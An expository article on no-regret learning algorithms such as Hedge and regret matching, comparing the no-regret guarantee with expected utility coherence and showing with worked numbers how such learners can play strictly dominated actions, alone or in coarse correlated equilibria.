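# Dominated actions and finite-horizon losses permitted by no-regret learners

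## What a no-regret learner guarantees and what expected utility theory demands

A no-regret learner is a rule, developed by computer scientists, for making the same choice repeatedly. It guarantees that, over many rounds, the amount by which its average payoff falls behind that of the best single action shrinks to zero, whatever the payoffs are. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) proposes that economists could assume no-regret when reasoning about software such as the programs sellers run on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads, much as they assume rationality when reasoning about people.

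Rationality in that older sense usually means following expected utility theory. The theory's ideal agent ranks all her options in one consistent order and always chooses the one with the highest expected utility, by her own probabilities. A no-regret learner need not do this. It can spend hundreds of rounds on an action that is worse than another in every circumstance, and its total losses can grow without limit while its average loss per round approaches zero.

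### Repeated choice and external regret

A learner has K actions and a horizon of T rounds. In each round it picks an action, perhaps at random, and collects that action's payoff, a number between 0 and 1. Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* gives the example of choosing a route to drive to work each day. The payoffs can come from any source, including chance, traffic, or an opponent who has studied the learner.

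After acting, a learner with full feedback sees the payoff each action would have given, while a learner with bandit feedback (named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine) sees only the payoff of the action it played.

External regret is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total. Three rounds with two actions are enough to compute one by hand:

| Round | A pays | B pays | Learner plays | Learner earns |
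|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | | 1 |

The best single action is A, which would have earned 2. The learner earned 1, so its external regret is 1, or a third per round. The sequence A, B, A would have earned 3, but external regret compares the learner only with a single action played in every round. A learner who had played that sequence would have a regret of minus 1. The calculation also treats the payoff columns as fixed. If an opponent produced them, external regret does not account for how that opponent would have reacted to a learner who played A every time.

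A learner is no-regret if its external regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, on every possible sequence of payoffs. Playing whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, which Hartline calls Follow the Leader, does not meet this condition. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the environment gives a payoff of 0 to the current leader and 1 to the other action. The learner then earns nothing, while always playing either action would earn about T/2.

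A cleverer deterministic rule does not help either. Anyone who knows the rule can work out its next move and set the payoff to 0 for that move and 1 for every other. The learner then earns nothing in T rounds. Some action went unplayed in at least half of those rounds and would have earned at least T/2, so the regret per round never drops below one half. The learner can avoid this by randomising, so that whoever sets the payoffs cannot know its next move.

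### Hedge

The standard randomised rule is Hedge, which also goes by the names exponential weights and multiplicative weights. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and then Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, developed it in the 1990s. With full feedback it works like this:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Play each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
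3. When the payoffs arrive, multiply each action's weight by exp(η × its payoff), and go back to step 2.

The number η (eta) is the learning rate. After any number of rounds, an action's weight is exp(η × its total payoff), so the probabilities depend on the past only through the total payoffs of the K actions.

Hedge's learning rate is usually set to η = √(8 ln K / T), which is 1.36 for the three-round table. In round 1, Hedge gives A and B equal probability, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A's payoff in that round is 1, which raises its weight to 3.89 and its probability to 0.80. In round 2, B has the payoff of 1, so Hedge's expected payoff is only 0.20. A and B now have equal totals, so Hedge returns to equal probabilities and expects 0.5 in round 3. Its expected total is 1.20, compared with 2 for A, so its regret is 0.80.

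With this learning rate, Hedge's expected external regret is at most √(T ln K / 2) on any sequence of payoffs. For three rounds the bound is 1.02, and the table's 0.80 is below that. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits the rate and the bound to Freund and Schapire.

The proof is short. Let W be the sum of the weights. W starts at K, and at the end it is at least as large as the best action's weight, exp(η × best total). Suppose that in some round Hedge's expected payoff is g. Then W grows in that round by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities confined between 0 and 1. Multiplying the T factors together gives

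exp(η × best total) ≤ K × exp(η × Hedge's total + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln K)/η comes from starting without knowing which action is best, and it is large when the learner adapts slowly. The term ηT/8 comes from reacting to noise and is large when the learner adapts fast. Setting η = √(8 ln K / T) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then √(T ln K / 2).

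For two actions, the bound is about 59 at T = 10,000 and about 589 at T = 1,000,000, or 0.0059 and 0.00059 per round. A hundredfold increase in the number of rounds multiplies the total by ten and divides the average by ten. The number of actions matters much less, since going from 2 to 1,000 at T = 10,000 raises the bound only from 59 to 186.

Other sources give different constants because they use simpler proofs. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives √(2T ln K), which is 118 for two actions and 10,000 rounds, and leaves the tighter bound as an exercise. Hartline's bound is 2√(T ln K), or 167. The algorithms are essentially the same, and all the bounds grow with the square root of T.

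The setting η = √(8 ln K / T) requires the learner to know T at the start. A learner who doesn't know T can use the decreasing rate η = 2√(ln K / t) in round t. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) reports that this keeps the regret below √(T ln K) for every T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 83, compared with 59 when T is known.

Regret bounds are larger under bandit feedback, because the learner has to estimate the payoffs of the actions it didn't play. It usually does this by dividing the payoff it received by the probability with which it played that action, and recording zero for all the others. If it plays B with probability 0.2 and earns 0.6, it records a 3 for B. Over many draws, B's record averages the correct payoff, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, but any single entry may be far off. Peter Auer and colleagues built the algorithm Exp3 on this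 idea. For a closely related variant, *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states a regret bound of √(2KT ln K), provided that the environment fixes the payoffs in advance. With K = 10 actions and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is 679, against 107 for full feedback. Bandit learners of this kind are still no-regret, since their bound also grows only as the square root of T.

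### Mean-based learners and swap regret

Hedge almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly behind another's, though the no-regret guarantee does not require this. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) formalize this behavior in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total trails another's by more than γT. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that goes to zero as T grows.

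At T = 10,000 with two actions, Hedge's learning rate is 0.0235. An action that is 200 points behind gets a probability of 0.9%, but one that is 20 points behind still gets 38%, because a 20-point gap over 10,000 rounds is too small to count as clearly behind. Deng and colleagues credit Mark Braverman and colleagues with proving that Hedge, the common variants of Exp3 and several other popular rules are all mean-based. A mean-based rule can still perform badly. Follow the Leader is the purest example of one, and it can lose half a point per round.

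Swap regret is a stricter measure than external regret. It is the most a learner could have gained by replacing some of its actions, each with a single alternative in every round it was played. Suppose that over two rounds action A pays ½ and then 0, B pays 0 and then ½, and C pays 1 and then 0. A learner who plays A and then B earns 1, the same as playing C in both rounds, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is ½, because playing C in place of A would have gained that much. Some learners do keep swap regret low, but they need more rounds and computation than learners that keep only external regret low.

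### What expected utility theory demands

Expected utility theory begins from preferences. The axioms below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

Expected utility theory requires an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.

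Under the independence axiom, a component shared by two gambles should not affect how an agent ranks them. Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate this axiom. One of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. Gamble 1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Gamble 2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. Many people prefer gamble 2. If both gambles instead pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to gamble 1. The switch violates independence because the payoffs on those tickets are the same for both gambles before and after the change.

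An action is strictly dominated if a single alternative, or a mixture of alternatives, gives a higher payoff whatever else happens. An expected utility maximiser never picks such an action when her choice has no effect on later payoffs, because the alternative or mixture has a higher expected payoff whatever probabilities she assigns to what else might happen.

Intransitive preferences can lead to a dominated result in a different way. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, trades it for B, trades B for C, and then pays a dollar to get A back. She could have kept A and the dollar. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they dispute whether the threat of such losses can justify the axioms.

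**One utility function and one set of probabilities.** John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies the ordering axioms, independence and a technical continuity condition chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Their proof assumed gambles with known odds. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and showed, from a richer set of axioms, that the agent's preferences also determine a single probability function. For instance, if she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she must think heads more likely. Over a sequence of rounds, she keeps the same utility function and revises her probabilities as she gets new evidence.

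Together these demands make up expected utility coherence, the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists challenges to it from unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### A constraint on every choice against a constraint on an average

Coherence applies to each choice an agent makes. Two answers to Allais's gambles can show that she violates independence, and a single strictly dominated choice with no later consequences shows that she violates the rule against domination. The no-regret guarantee places no limit on any particular choice, or on any fixed number of them, so no such evidence can show that a learner lacks it. Suppose we run Hedge for a million rounds but replace its first 1,000 choices with the worst available and then start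 Hedge afresh. The replacement adds at most 1,000 to the regret, or a thousandth of a point per round. The modified rule is still no-regret if the number of replaced choices grows like the square root of T, which is 1,000 when T is a million.

Hartline describes no-regret as "a relaxed notion of rationality" and as a kind of lower bound on it, because an agent who best-responds to what others do also has no regret. This holds for an agent whose beliefs about the others are correct, but coherence doesn't require correct beliefs. Suppose an agent bets on a coin 10,000 times, earning 1 for each correct call. She is sure that the tosses are independent and that heads has a 90% chance each time, but the coin lands tails every time. Because she believes past tosses carry no information about the next one, she calls heads in every round. She has satisfied every axiom, and her external regret is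 10,000. Hedge would have an expected regret of at most 59 on the same tosses.

So an agent can meet either standard while failing the other. Coherence requires her choices to fit with one another and with her beliefs, while the no-regret guarantee is about how those choices turned out in total.

### Why anyone proposed the weaker standard

The idea goes back to the statistician James Hannan, who showed in 1957 that a player in a repeated game can do about as well in the long run as the best fixed action, without knowing beforehand how the opponent will play. His result attracted little notice for decades. Computer scientists reached similar results while studying how to combine forecasts from several experts. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues analysed forecasters without assuming anything about how the sequence they had to predict was generated.

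Without that assumption, an expected utility maximiser lacks the probabilities she needs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that risk cannot be defined without a probabilistic model, so they judge a forecaster by the loss it accumulates over many rounds. Regret is the difference between that loss and what a simple benchmark would have lost on the same data, so calculating it requires no prior.

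Hedge also takes less computation than maximizing expected utility with a fully general prior. With two actions, payoffs of 0 or 1 and only ten rounds, there are over a million possible payoff tables (4 to the power of 10). A fully general prior assigns a probability to each, and the agent has to update them all, while Hedge keeps two running totals. In games, an agent who wants to respond to rational opponents may also have to find an equilibrium first. As Hartline explains, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in reasonable time for every two-player game.

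## One learner choosing a plainly worse action hundreds of times

Suppose action A pays 0.5 in every round and action B pays 0.4. The learner has full feedback, and its choices don't affect the payoffs. B is strictly dominated, and anyone who watched both payoffs for a few rounds would stop choosing it. Hedge, tuned for 10,000 rounds, plays B about 295 times in expectation over those rounds.

### Counting the plays

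At this horizon Hedge's learning rate η is about 0.0235. Before round t, A's total is ahead by 0.1 × (t − 1), so A's weight is exp(0.00235 × (t − 1)) times B's. The chance that Hedge plays B in round t is therefore

1 / (1 + exp(0.00235 × (t − 1))).

| Round | Chance of playing B | Expected plays of B before this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 101 | 44% | 47 |
| 501 | 24% | 180 |
| 1,001 | 8.7% | 256 |
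| 2,001 | 0.9% | 291 |

After observing that A's reward was exactly 0.1 higher than B's in each of the first 100 rounds, the learner still has a 44% chance of picking B in round 101, because A's total lead is only 10 points.

The sum of the whole column is approximately the area under 1/(1 + exp(cx)) from x = 0 onwards, which is ln 2 / c. Here c is the learning rate times the gap, 0.00235, so the area is about 294. Adding the rounds one by one gives 294.6. Each play of B adds 0.1 points to the loss, for a total of about 29.5 points, or 0.003 per round.

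The total loss hardly depends on the size of the gap. Hedge plays B about ln 2 / (η × gap) times and loses the gap each time, so it loses about ln 2 / η in total. If B's payoff were 0.5 lower than A's, Hedge would play B about 59 times and again lose about 29.5 points. The loss is smaller only when the gap is too small for A to build a large lead before the last round. With a gap of 0.001, A leads by just 10 points after 10,000 rounds. Hedge plays B about 4,700 times but loses only 4.7 points.

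The quantity ln 2 / η is also the first of the two terms in Hedge's regret bound. It grows with the horizon because a longer horizon calls for a lower learning rate. At T = 1,000,000 the rate is 0.00235, Hedge plays B about 2,940 times, and the loss is 294 points. With ten actions, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, the loss at T = 10,000 is ln 10 / η, or about 54.

*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* proves that this growth with √T occurs even in a very easy case, where the best action has reward 1 in every round and all the others have reward 0. The proof uses the early rounds, when the bad actions together still have at least half the weight of the good one, so Hedge picks a bad action with probability at least 1/3. The number of these rounds is proportional to √T.

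### A learning rate that shrinks over time

Much of this loss comes from fixing the learning rate in advance. Suppose Hedge instead uses the rate √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t and applies it to the whole record so far. This rate is much higher than the fixed rate in early rounds and falls to the same value at round 10,000. The chance of playing B at round 101 is then under 9%, compared with 44% with the fixed rate.

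A's lead grows in proportion to t and the rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, so the exponent grows like √t. The chance of playing B is roughly 1/(1 + exp(0.235√t)), and the area under that curve is finite. It comes to about 30 plays and a loss of 3 points, however long the game goes on. (The slightly lower rate 2√(ln K / t) gives about 60 plays.)

The learner plays the worse action about 0.3 divided by the square of the gap times, so its total loss is about 0.3 divided by the gap: 3 points for a gap of 0.1, 30 for a gap of 0.01 and 300 for a gap of 0.001, if the game lasts long enough to reach that total. Over 10,000 rounds, the two versions of Hedge compare as follows.

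| Gap per round | Fixed rate: plays of B | Fixed rate: loss | Shrinking rate: plays of B | Shrinking rate: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 295 | 29.5 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2,559 | 25.6 | 1,862 | 18.6 |
| 0.001 | 4,706 | 4.7 | 4,609 | 4.6 |

For any fixed gap, the shrinking learning rate keeps the total loss bounded as T grows, but for any fixed T, some gap makes the loss large. The worst gap is close to 0.01 at T = 10,000 and close to 0.001 at T = 1,000,000. The loss at the second is 186 points, ten times the loss at the first. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* proves both results for general numbers of actions. With three or more actions and independent random payoffs, it bounds the loss by (4 ln K + 25) divided by the gap, whatever T is. If the gap may shrink as T grows, the loss is again of order √T.

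The same analysis applies to the doubling trick, another common way to handle an unknown horizon. The learner guesses a short horizon, and each time that horizon runs out, the learner doubles the guess and restarts Hedge with equal weights. Each restart discards the evidence against B, and the total loss is again of order √T.

### Why the learner cannot simply drop the loser

Follow the Leader would have done far better than either version of Hedge. It guesses in round 1 and never plays B again, an expected loss of 0.05 points. But it fails when the leading action pays nothing in round after round. This can happen without anyone watching the learner or reacting to it, since someone could write down all the payoffs in advance, as here:

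| Round | A pays | B pays | Leader before the round | Follow the Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | none; it plays A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A, by 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | B, by 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | A, by 0.5 | 0 |

The pattern of rounds 2 and 3 then repeats. After 10,000 rounds, B has 5,000 points, A has 4,999.5, and Follow the Leader has 0.5.

Hartline's analysis of an imaginary rule, Be the Leader, helps explain when this happens. Be the Leader plays the action that will have the highest total after the current round's payoffs, which requires foresight. It earns at least as much as the best single action. Follow the Leader differs from Be the Leader only in rounds when the lead changes, and it loses at most one point to Be the Leader in each of them. Follow the Leader's regret is therefore no more than the number of lead changes. The lead never changes when A is always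 better, but in the table it changes in every round after the first.

Hedge does much better on the alternating sequence. The action that is about to pay is always half a point behind, and at a learning rate of 0.0235 a half-point deficit lowers its probability only from 50% to 49.7%. Over 10,000 rounds, this small error adds up to a regret of 29.7, almost exactly what Hedge loses when A is always 0.1 better. The standard learning rate makes these two losses equal, and changing it trades one against the other. These are the losses over 10,000 rounds:

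| Rule | A always pays 0.1 more | Lead alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Leader | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Hedge, rate 0.235 | 3.0 | 294 |
| Hedge, rate 0.0235 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Hedge, rate √(8 ln 2 / t) | 3.0 | 58 |

The 295 plays of B are, in effect, a loss the learner accepts to guard against a larger one. The shrinking rate gives a better tradeoff than the fixed one, cutting the loss by nine tenths in the first column and doubling it in the second.

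Other rules stop playing B altogether. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) studies a family of rules that turn total payoffs into probabilities, working in continuous time. Under all of them, the probability of playing a dominated action tends to zero, whatever the other players do. Under Hedge it falls exponentially, at a speed set by the learning rate times the gap, and never reaches zero. Under a rule that projects the totals onto the nearest set of probabilities, it reaches zero in finite time. With A and B and a rate of 0.0235, the projection rule plays B about 106 times and never after round 425. On the alternating sequence it loses 59 points, twice as much as Hedge at the same rate, so part of its advantage is that it reacts faster.

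How fast a learner can safely react depends on how noisy its information is. Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016), in *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging*, considered players who start close to an equilibrium in which everyone has a single best action. If the players observe their expected payoffs exactly, any increase in the learning rate speeds up their convergence. If their observations contain random errors, an unlucky run of errors can push them away from the equilibrium for good, so the rate has to shrink.

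*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) analyses AdaHedge, a version of Hedge that sets its learning rate from the data. Its regret stays bounded when payoffs are random and one action takes a clear lead quickly enough, and it still has a worst-case guarantee. The study on Hedge's optimality compared AdaHedge with the other rules on ten actions that lose a point with probabilities of 0.3 (one action), 0.4 (two) and 0.5 (seven). Averaged over 50 runs, AdaHedge, Follow the Leader and Hedge with a shrinking rate all settled at a small constant regret, while Hedge with a fixed rate and the doubling trick did worse. In a second test, two of three actions swapped the lead for about 80 rounds before one took it permanently. Follow the Leader lost heavily in the first phase, and fixed-rate Hedge lost steadily in the second.

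### When the learner sees only its own payoff

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to play B to learn what B pays, so it can never safely stop playing B. Suppose A always pays 0.5, while B pays 0.4 for the first 1,000 rounds and 1 for the remaining 9,000. A learner that gave up on B after round 1,000 would never discover the change and would end with about 5,000 points, while always playing B would have earned 9,400.

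Hartline's version of the bandit rule Exp3 prevents this by choosing an action at random with a small probability in every round. His setting for two actions and 10,000 rounds makes that probability 5.2%, so the learner plays B at least 2.6% of the time, however strong the evidence against it. These random choices alone produce about 259 plays of B and a loss of 26 points. With the setting for a million rounds, they produce about 5,600 plays. Better-tuned bandit rules choose at random less often. Some combine a worst-case guarantee with a loss that grows only like the logarithm of T when payoffs are random with a fixed gap, whereas under full feedback the shrinking rate stopped the growth completely.

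The difficulty is greater in games with several players, where an action may become dominated only after another player has dropped one of theirs. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) illustrates this with George Akerlof's used-car market. Equal numbers of sellers own cars worth $1,000, $500 and nothing to a buyer, and buyers can't tell the cars apart. No buyer will pay more than the average value, $500, so owners of the best cars, who value them at $800, leave the market. The remaining cars are worth $250 on average, so buyers stop offering more than that, and owners of the middling cars, who value them at $400, leave too.

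Wu and colleagues proved that when players receive only noisy reports of their own payoffs, a broad family of standard no-regret rules can take exponentially many rounds to work through such a chain. Rules with low swap regret can be just as slow. The delay comes from the payoffs players accumulated in early rounds, when the actions that are later eliminated still looked good. Their own rule, Exp3-DH, gradually discounts old payoffs and finishes in a polynomial number of rounds when everyone uses it. With a single player there is no chain, and the task reduces to finding the best action by sampling.

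### Is the learner irrational?

*On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) calls the elimination of dominated strategies "a fundamental rationality requirement" for a learning process, and proves that a broad class of learning rules meets it even with noisy payoffs. This requirement concerns only the long run, and Hedge meets it because its probability of playing B goes to zero. The no-regret condition alone doesn't guarantee this. A stricter objection is that a rational agent would never play B, and whether that is fair depends on what the agent knows.

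An expected utility maximiser who knows the true payoff table never plays B, because B is dominated, but one who doesn't know the table may well try it. Suppose she knows that one action yields 0.5 every round and the other 0.4, but not which is which. She picks one at random, so she has a 50% chance of playing B in round 1. With full feedback she then learns which action is better and doesn't play B again, so she plays B 0.5 times on average.

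When payoffs are noisy, she can choose the worse action even while making the best choice given what she knows. Suppose A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and B pays 1 with probability 0.4, independently each round, and otherwise they pay nothing. She knows that the odds are fixed and starts with the same beliefs about both actions. Her best choice is then the action with the higher total so far, so she plays Follow the Leader, which Hartline notes is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. B will sometimes be ahead by luck. In each round, the difference between the totals moves one point towards A with probability 0.3 and one point towards B with probability 0.2. If the game never ends, B is ahead in 20 rounds on average and the two are tied in 10. She plays B whenever it is ahead and in half of the ties, so on average she plays it 25 times and loses 2.5 points.

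Those 25 plays don't count against her. Hedge's 295 plays are harder to justify, because they occur without noise. An expected utility maximiser would choose between A and B with nearly equal probability in round 101 only if she believed they had the same expected payoff in that round, even though their average payoffs had differed over the previous hundred. Some prior beliefs would permit this, such as the belief that past payoffs are uninformative about future ones. But an agent with that belief would have no reason to play B with lower probability in round 2,001 than in round 101, as Hedge does.

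Hedge, by contrast, makes this choice because it has to do well on every sequence, including the alternating one, and it assigns no probabilities that would let it discount sequences that seem far-fetched. One can reasonably object that a sensible agent would discount them after a hundred identical rounds. But an agent that does so and is wrong can lose half a point per round indefinitely, while Hedge's loss on B is 0.003 per round. The better policy depends on how likely it is that someone is setting the payoffs against the learner.

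### Deleting dominated actions first

If the learner has the payoff table, it can delete every strictly dominated action and run Hedge on the rest. In the example, this leaves only A, so the loss is zero.

Deleting dominated actions never weakens the no-regret guarantee. A dominated action earns less in every round than some alternative or mixture of alternatives. The mixture's total is a weighted average of the totals of its actions, so at least one of them earns more overall than the dominated action. The best single action in hindsight is therefore never dominated, and deletion doesn't change the learner's benchmark. Deletion may also lower the regret bound. If 998 of 1,000 actions are dominated, deleting them reduces it from 186 to 59 at T = 10,000.

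A learner who is fairly sure of the table can start Hedge with unequal weights. If B starts with a probability of 1% instead of 50%, Hedge plays it about 4 times instead of 295. But the guarantee is weaker if the table is wrong. The ln K in the regret bound becomes the logarithm of 1 over the better action's starting probability, so if B is better, the bound is 225 instead of 59.

A learner without a payoff table has to build one first. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) describes the direct method. The players try every combination of actions many times, average the noisy payoffs, remove the actions that are dominated in these estimates, repeat the removal until no dominated actions remain, and then learn on what is left. Even for two players with two actions each, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the paper's formula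 requires about 130,000 trials of each of the four combinations, or 520,000 rounds. The formula's constants are larger than necessary, but that much preparation makes no sense in a game of 10,000 rounds, where Hedge would lose 29.5 points in total.

More players make the problem worse, since B is dominated only if it is worse against everything the others might jointly do. With ten players and ten actions each, the other nine have a billion joint choices. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether one action survives repeated elimination can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players. To avoid this, they start from an arbitrary combination of actions and repeatedly replace each player's action with the best reply to the others' current ones, without trying to identify every dominated action. A best reply to actions that survive some number of rounds of elimination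 survives one more round, so after enough repetitions the combination contains no dominated actions. This takes a number of samples polynomial in the number of players.

Even a learner with a perfect payoff table will play some actions that turn out to be worse in every round. Suppose B yields 0.4 when the opponent plays left and 0.6 when the opponent plays right, while A yields 0.5 either way. B is not dominated, so it survives deletion. If the opponent then plays left 10,000 times, Hedge plays B about 295 times and loses the same 29.5 points as before. An expected utility maximiser who knew the table could also have chosen B in the early rounds if she thought the opponent would probably play right.

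## Two learners who play only dominated actions and have no regret

When a single learner gets 0.5 from action A and 0.4 from action B in every round, each play of B adds 0.1 to its regret, so a no-regret learner has to play B in a shrinking share of the rounds. But in some games, two learners playing each other can both choose strictly dominated actions in every round and have no regret.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

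After two players have played a game for T rounds, their pattern of joint play is the fraction of rounds in which each combination of their actions came up, such as "both played A in half the rounds and both played B in the other half".

A mediator could draw combinations at random from this pattern and tell each player which action to take. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always take one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player would gain on average by hearing the recommended action first and then deciding whether to replace it.

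The most a player could gain per round by always taking one fixed action, with the other player's moves held fixed, is the player's external regret divided by T. So if every player's regret per round goes to zero, their pattern of play gets closer to satisfying the definition. For example, if two Hedge learners with four actions each play 10,000 rounds, neither can expect to gain more than 0.0083 per round from a fixed action.

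Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, call this set of patterns the Hannan set, after James Hannan. The set is usually large, and play need not settle on any one pattern in it. They show that the set can even include patterns made up entirely of strictly dominated actions.

### A coordination game with penalised copies

Their example starts from a simple coordination game. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Then each player gets two more actions, A⁻ and B⁻, which count as A and B for the purpose of matching but cost the player who uses them a penalty of ε. With ε = 0.2, a player's payoffs are:

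| Player's action | Other plays A or A⁻ | Other plays B or B⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A⁻ | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| B⁻ | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A⁻ is always 0.2 worse than A, and B⁻ is always 0.2 worse than B, so both copies are strictly dominated. (Two payoffs are below 0 here, but rescaling the table would not change any comparison.)

Suppose both players choose A⁻ in odd rounds and B⁻ in even rounds. They match every time and earn 0.8 per round. The table below compares one player's total over 10,000 rounds with the totals other choices would have given against the same opponent moves.

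| Player's choices | Total |
|---|---|
| A⁻ and B⁻ in turn (actual play) | 8,000 |
| A in every round | 5,000 |
| B in every round | 5,000 |
| A⁻ in every round, or B⁻ in every round | 3,000 |
| A in place of each A⁻, and B in place of each B⁻ | 10,000 |

The best fixed action earns 5,000, so the player's external regret is minus 3,000. In general the player earns 1 − ε per round and the best fixed action earns 1/2, so the regret is zero or less for any ε up to 1/2. Yet the player would have earned ε more in every round by playing the original action instead of its copy.

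This waste creates no external regret because A⁻ and B⁻ are dominated by different actions, and the benchmark allows only one action for the whole game. A player who always chose A⁻ against an opponent who always chose A would have a regret of 2,000, since always choosing A would have earned that much more. In the alternating pattern, always choosing A would match only half the time. By changing letters at the right moment, the players earn half a point more per round, before penalties, than any fixed action would. Their regret therefore becomes positive only if penalties average more than half a point per round.

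Swap regret does count the replacement in the last row, so learners with low swap regret cannot keep playing this way.

### No-regret rules that follow a bad schedule

A pattern may belong to the set even if no learner would arrive at it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that some no-regret learners do arrive at such patterns, even in games that economists and computer scientists regard as well behaved.

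One of their examples is a congestion game, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Two drivers each choose between two roads, and a road costs each driver 1 if she is alone on it and 2 if they share it. Each driver can also pay a toll of ε, which buys nothing, so paying it is strictly dominated on either road. Suppose both drivers pay the toll in every round and always take different roads, switching each time. Each has a cost of 1 + ε per round. A driver who always took the same road without the toll would share it half the time, at an average cost of 1.5. With ε = 0.2, each driver's total cost over 10,000 rounds is 12,000, against 15,000 for the best fixed action.

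Researchers value coarse correlated equilibria in such games because their total cost is always within a known factor of the lowest possible. For congestion games of this type, the factor is 2.5. The toll-paying pattern is well within that bound, since the drivers' joint cost is 2.4 per round and the lowest possible is 2. So a good bound on the total cost does not ensure that players avoid dominated actions. The drivers would also still have no regret if the costs changed slightly, because each would do strictly worse with any fixed action.

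To get learners to play the pattern, Piliouras and colleagues construct the following rule for each player:

1. Store a repeating schedule of one's own actions, together with the cost that each action should have at each step of the schedule.
2. Follow the schedule as long as the observed costs match the stored ones.
3. If they ever differ, switch permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm and start it afresh.

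When both players use this rule, neither ever abandons its schedule. In the toll game, each driver's total regret is at most 0.2 after any number of rounds, so the average regret over T rounds is at most 0.2/T. Against any other opponent, the rule abandons the schedule after the first mismatch, and its regret from then on is at most of order √T, so it meets the full no-regret condition. Each player needs to know only its own schedule and costs.

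The theorem describes the learning rules as "adversarially selected". The adversary is whoever picks the rules, knowing the game, and writes half of a bad pattern into each program. Nobody works against the learners once play begins. The proof therefore shows what the no-regret condition allows, but gives no reason to expect that a learner would find such a pattern by itself.

The technique also predates the theorem. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) note that for every coarse correlated equilibrium, some regret-minimising algorithms converge to it, and they sketch the same schedule with a fallback. Piliouras and colleagues' new result is that patterns made up only of dominated actions exist in congestion games and similar settings.

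Neither driver needs to keep paying the toll to preserve the arrangement. The toll costs ε however many people pay it, so a driver who stopped paying would leave the other's costs unchanged and would not trigger the switch. She would save 2,000 over 10,000 rounds at no risk. An expected utility maximiser who understood the game and the other driver's rule would stop paying at once.

Piliouras and colleagues also examine a stricter condition, the semicoarse correlated equilibrium, which gradient-based algorithms satisfy in the long run. In their example, players have actions A, A⁻ and C, and A⁻ is always 0.2 worse than A. Both players always choose the same action, which is A 40% of the time, A⁻ 20% and C 40%. Replacing A⁻ with A would gain 0.04 per round, but the condition doesn't test this replacement alone. One test also replaces A with A⁻, which loses 0.08. The pattern passes every test,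 although the players choose a strictly dominated action a fifth of the time.

### Common rules that abandon dominated actions

Commonly used learning rules behave differently. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret rules drops strictly dominated actions in two-player games. The best-known of these rules is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced. The player computes its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned per round by always taking that action. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to those regrets. If no action has positive regret, it plays a fixed default action.

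Suppose both players of the coordination game use regret matching and start with A⁻ as the default. After round 1, each has earned 0.8 but would have earned 1 by playing A. A is the only action with positive regret, so both play A from round 2 onwards.

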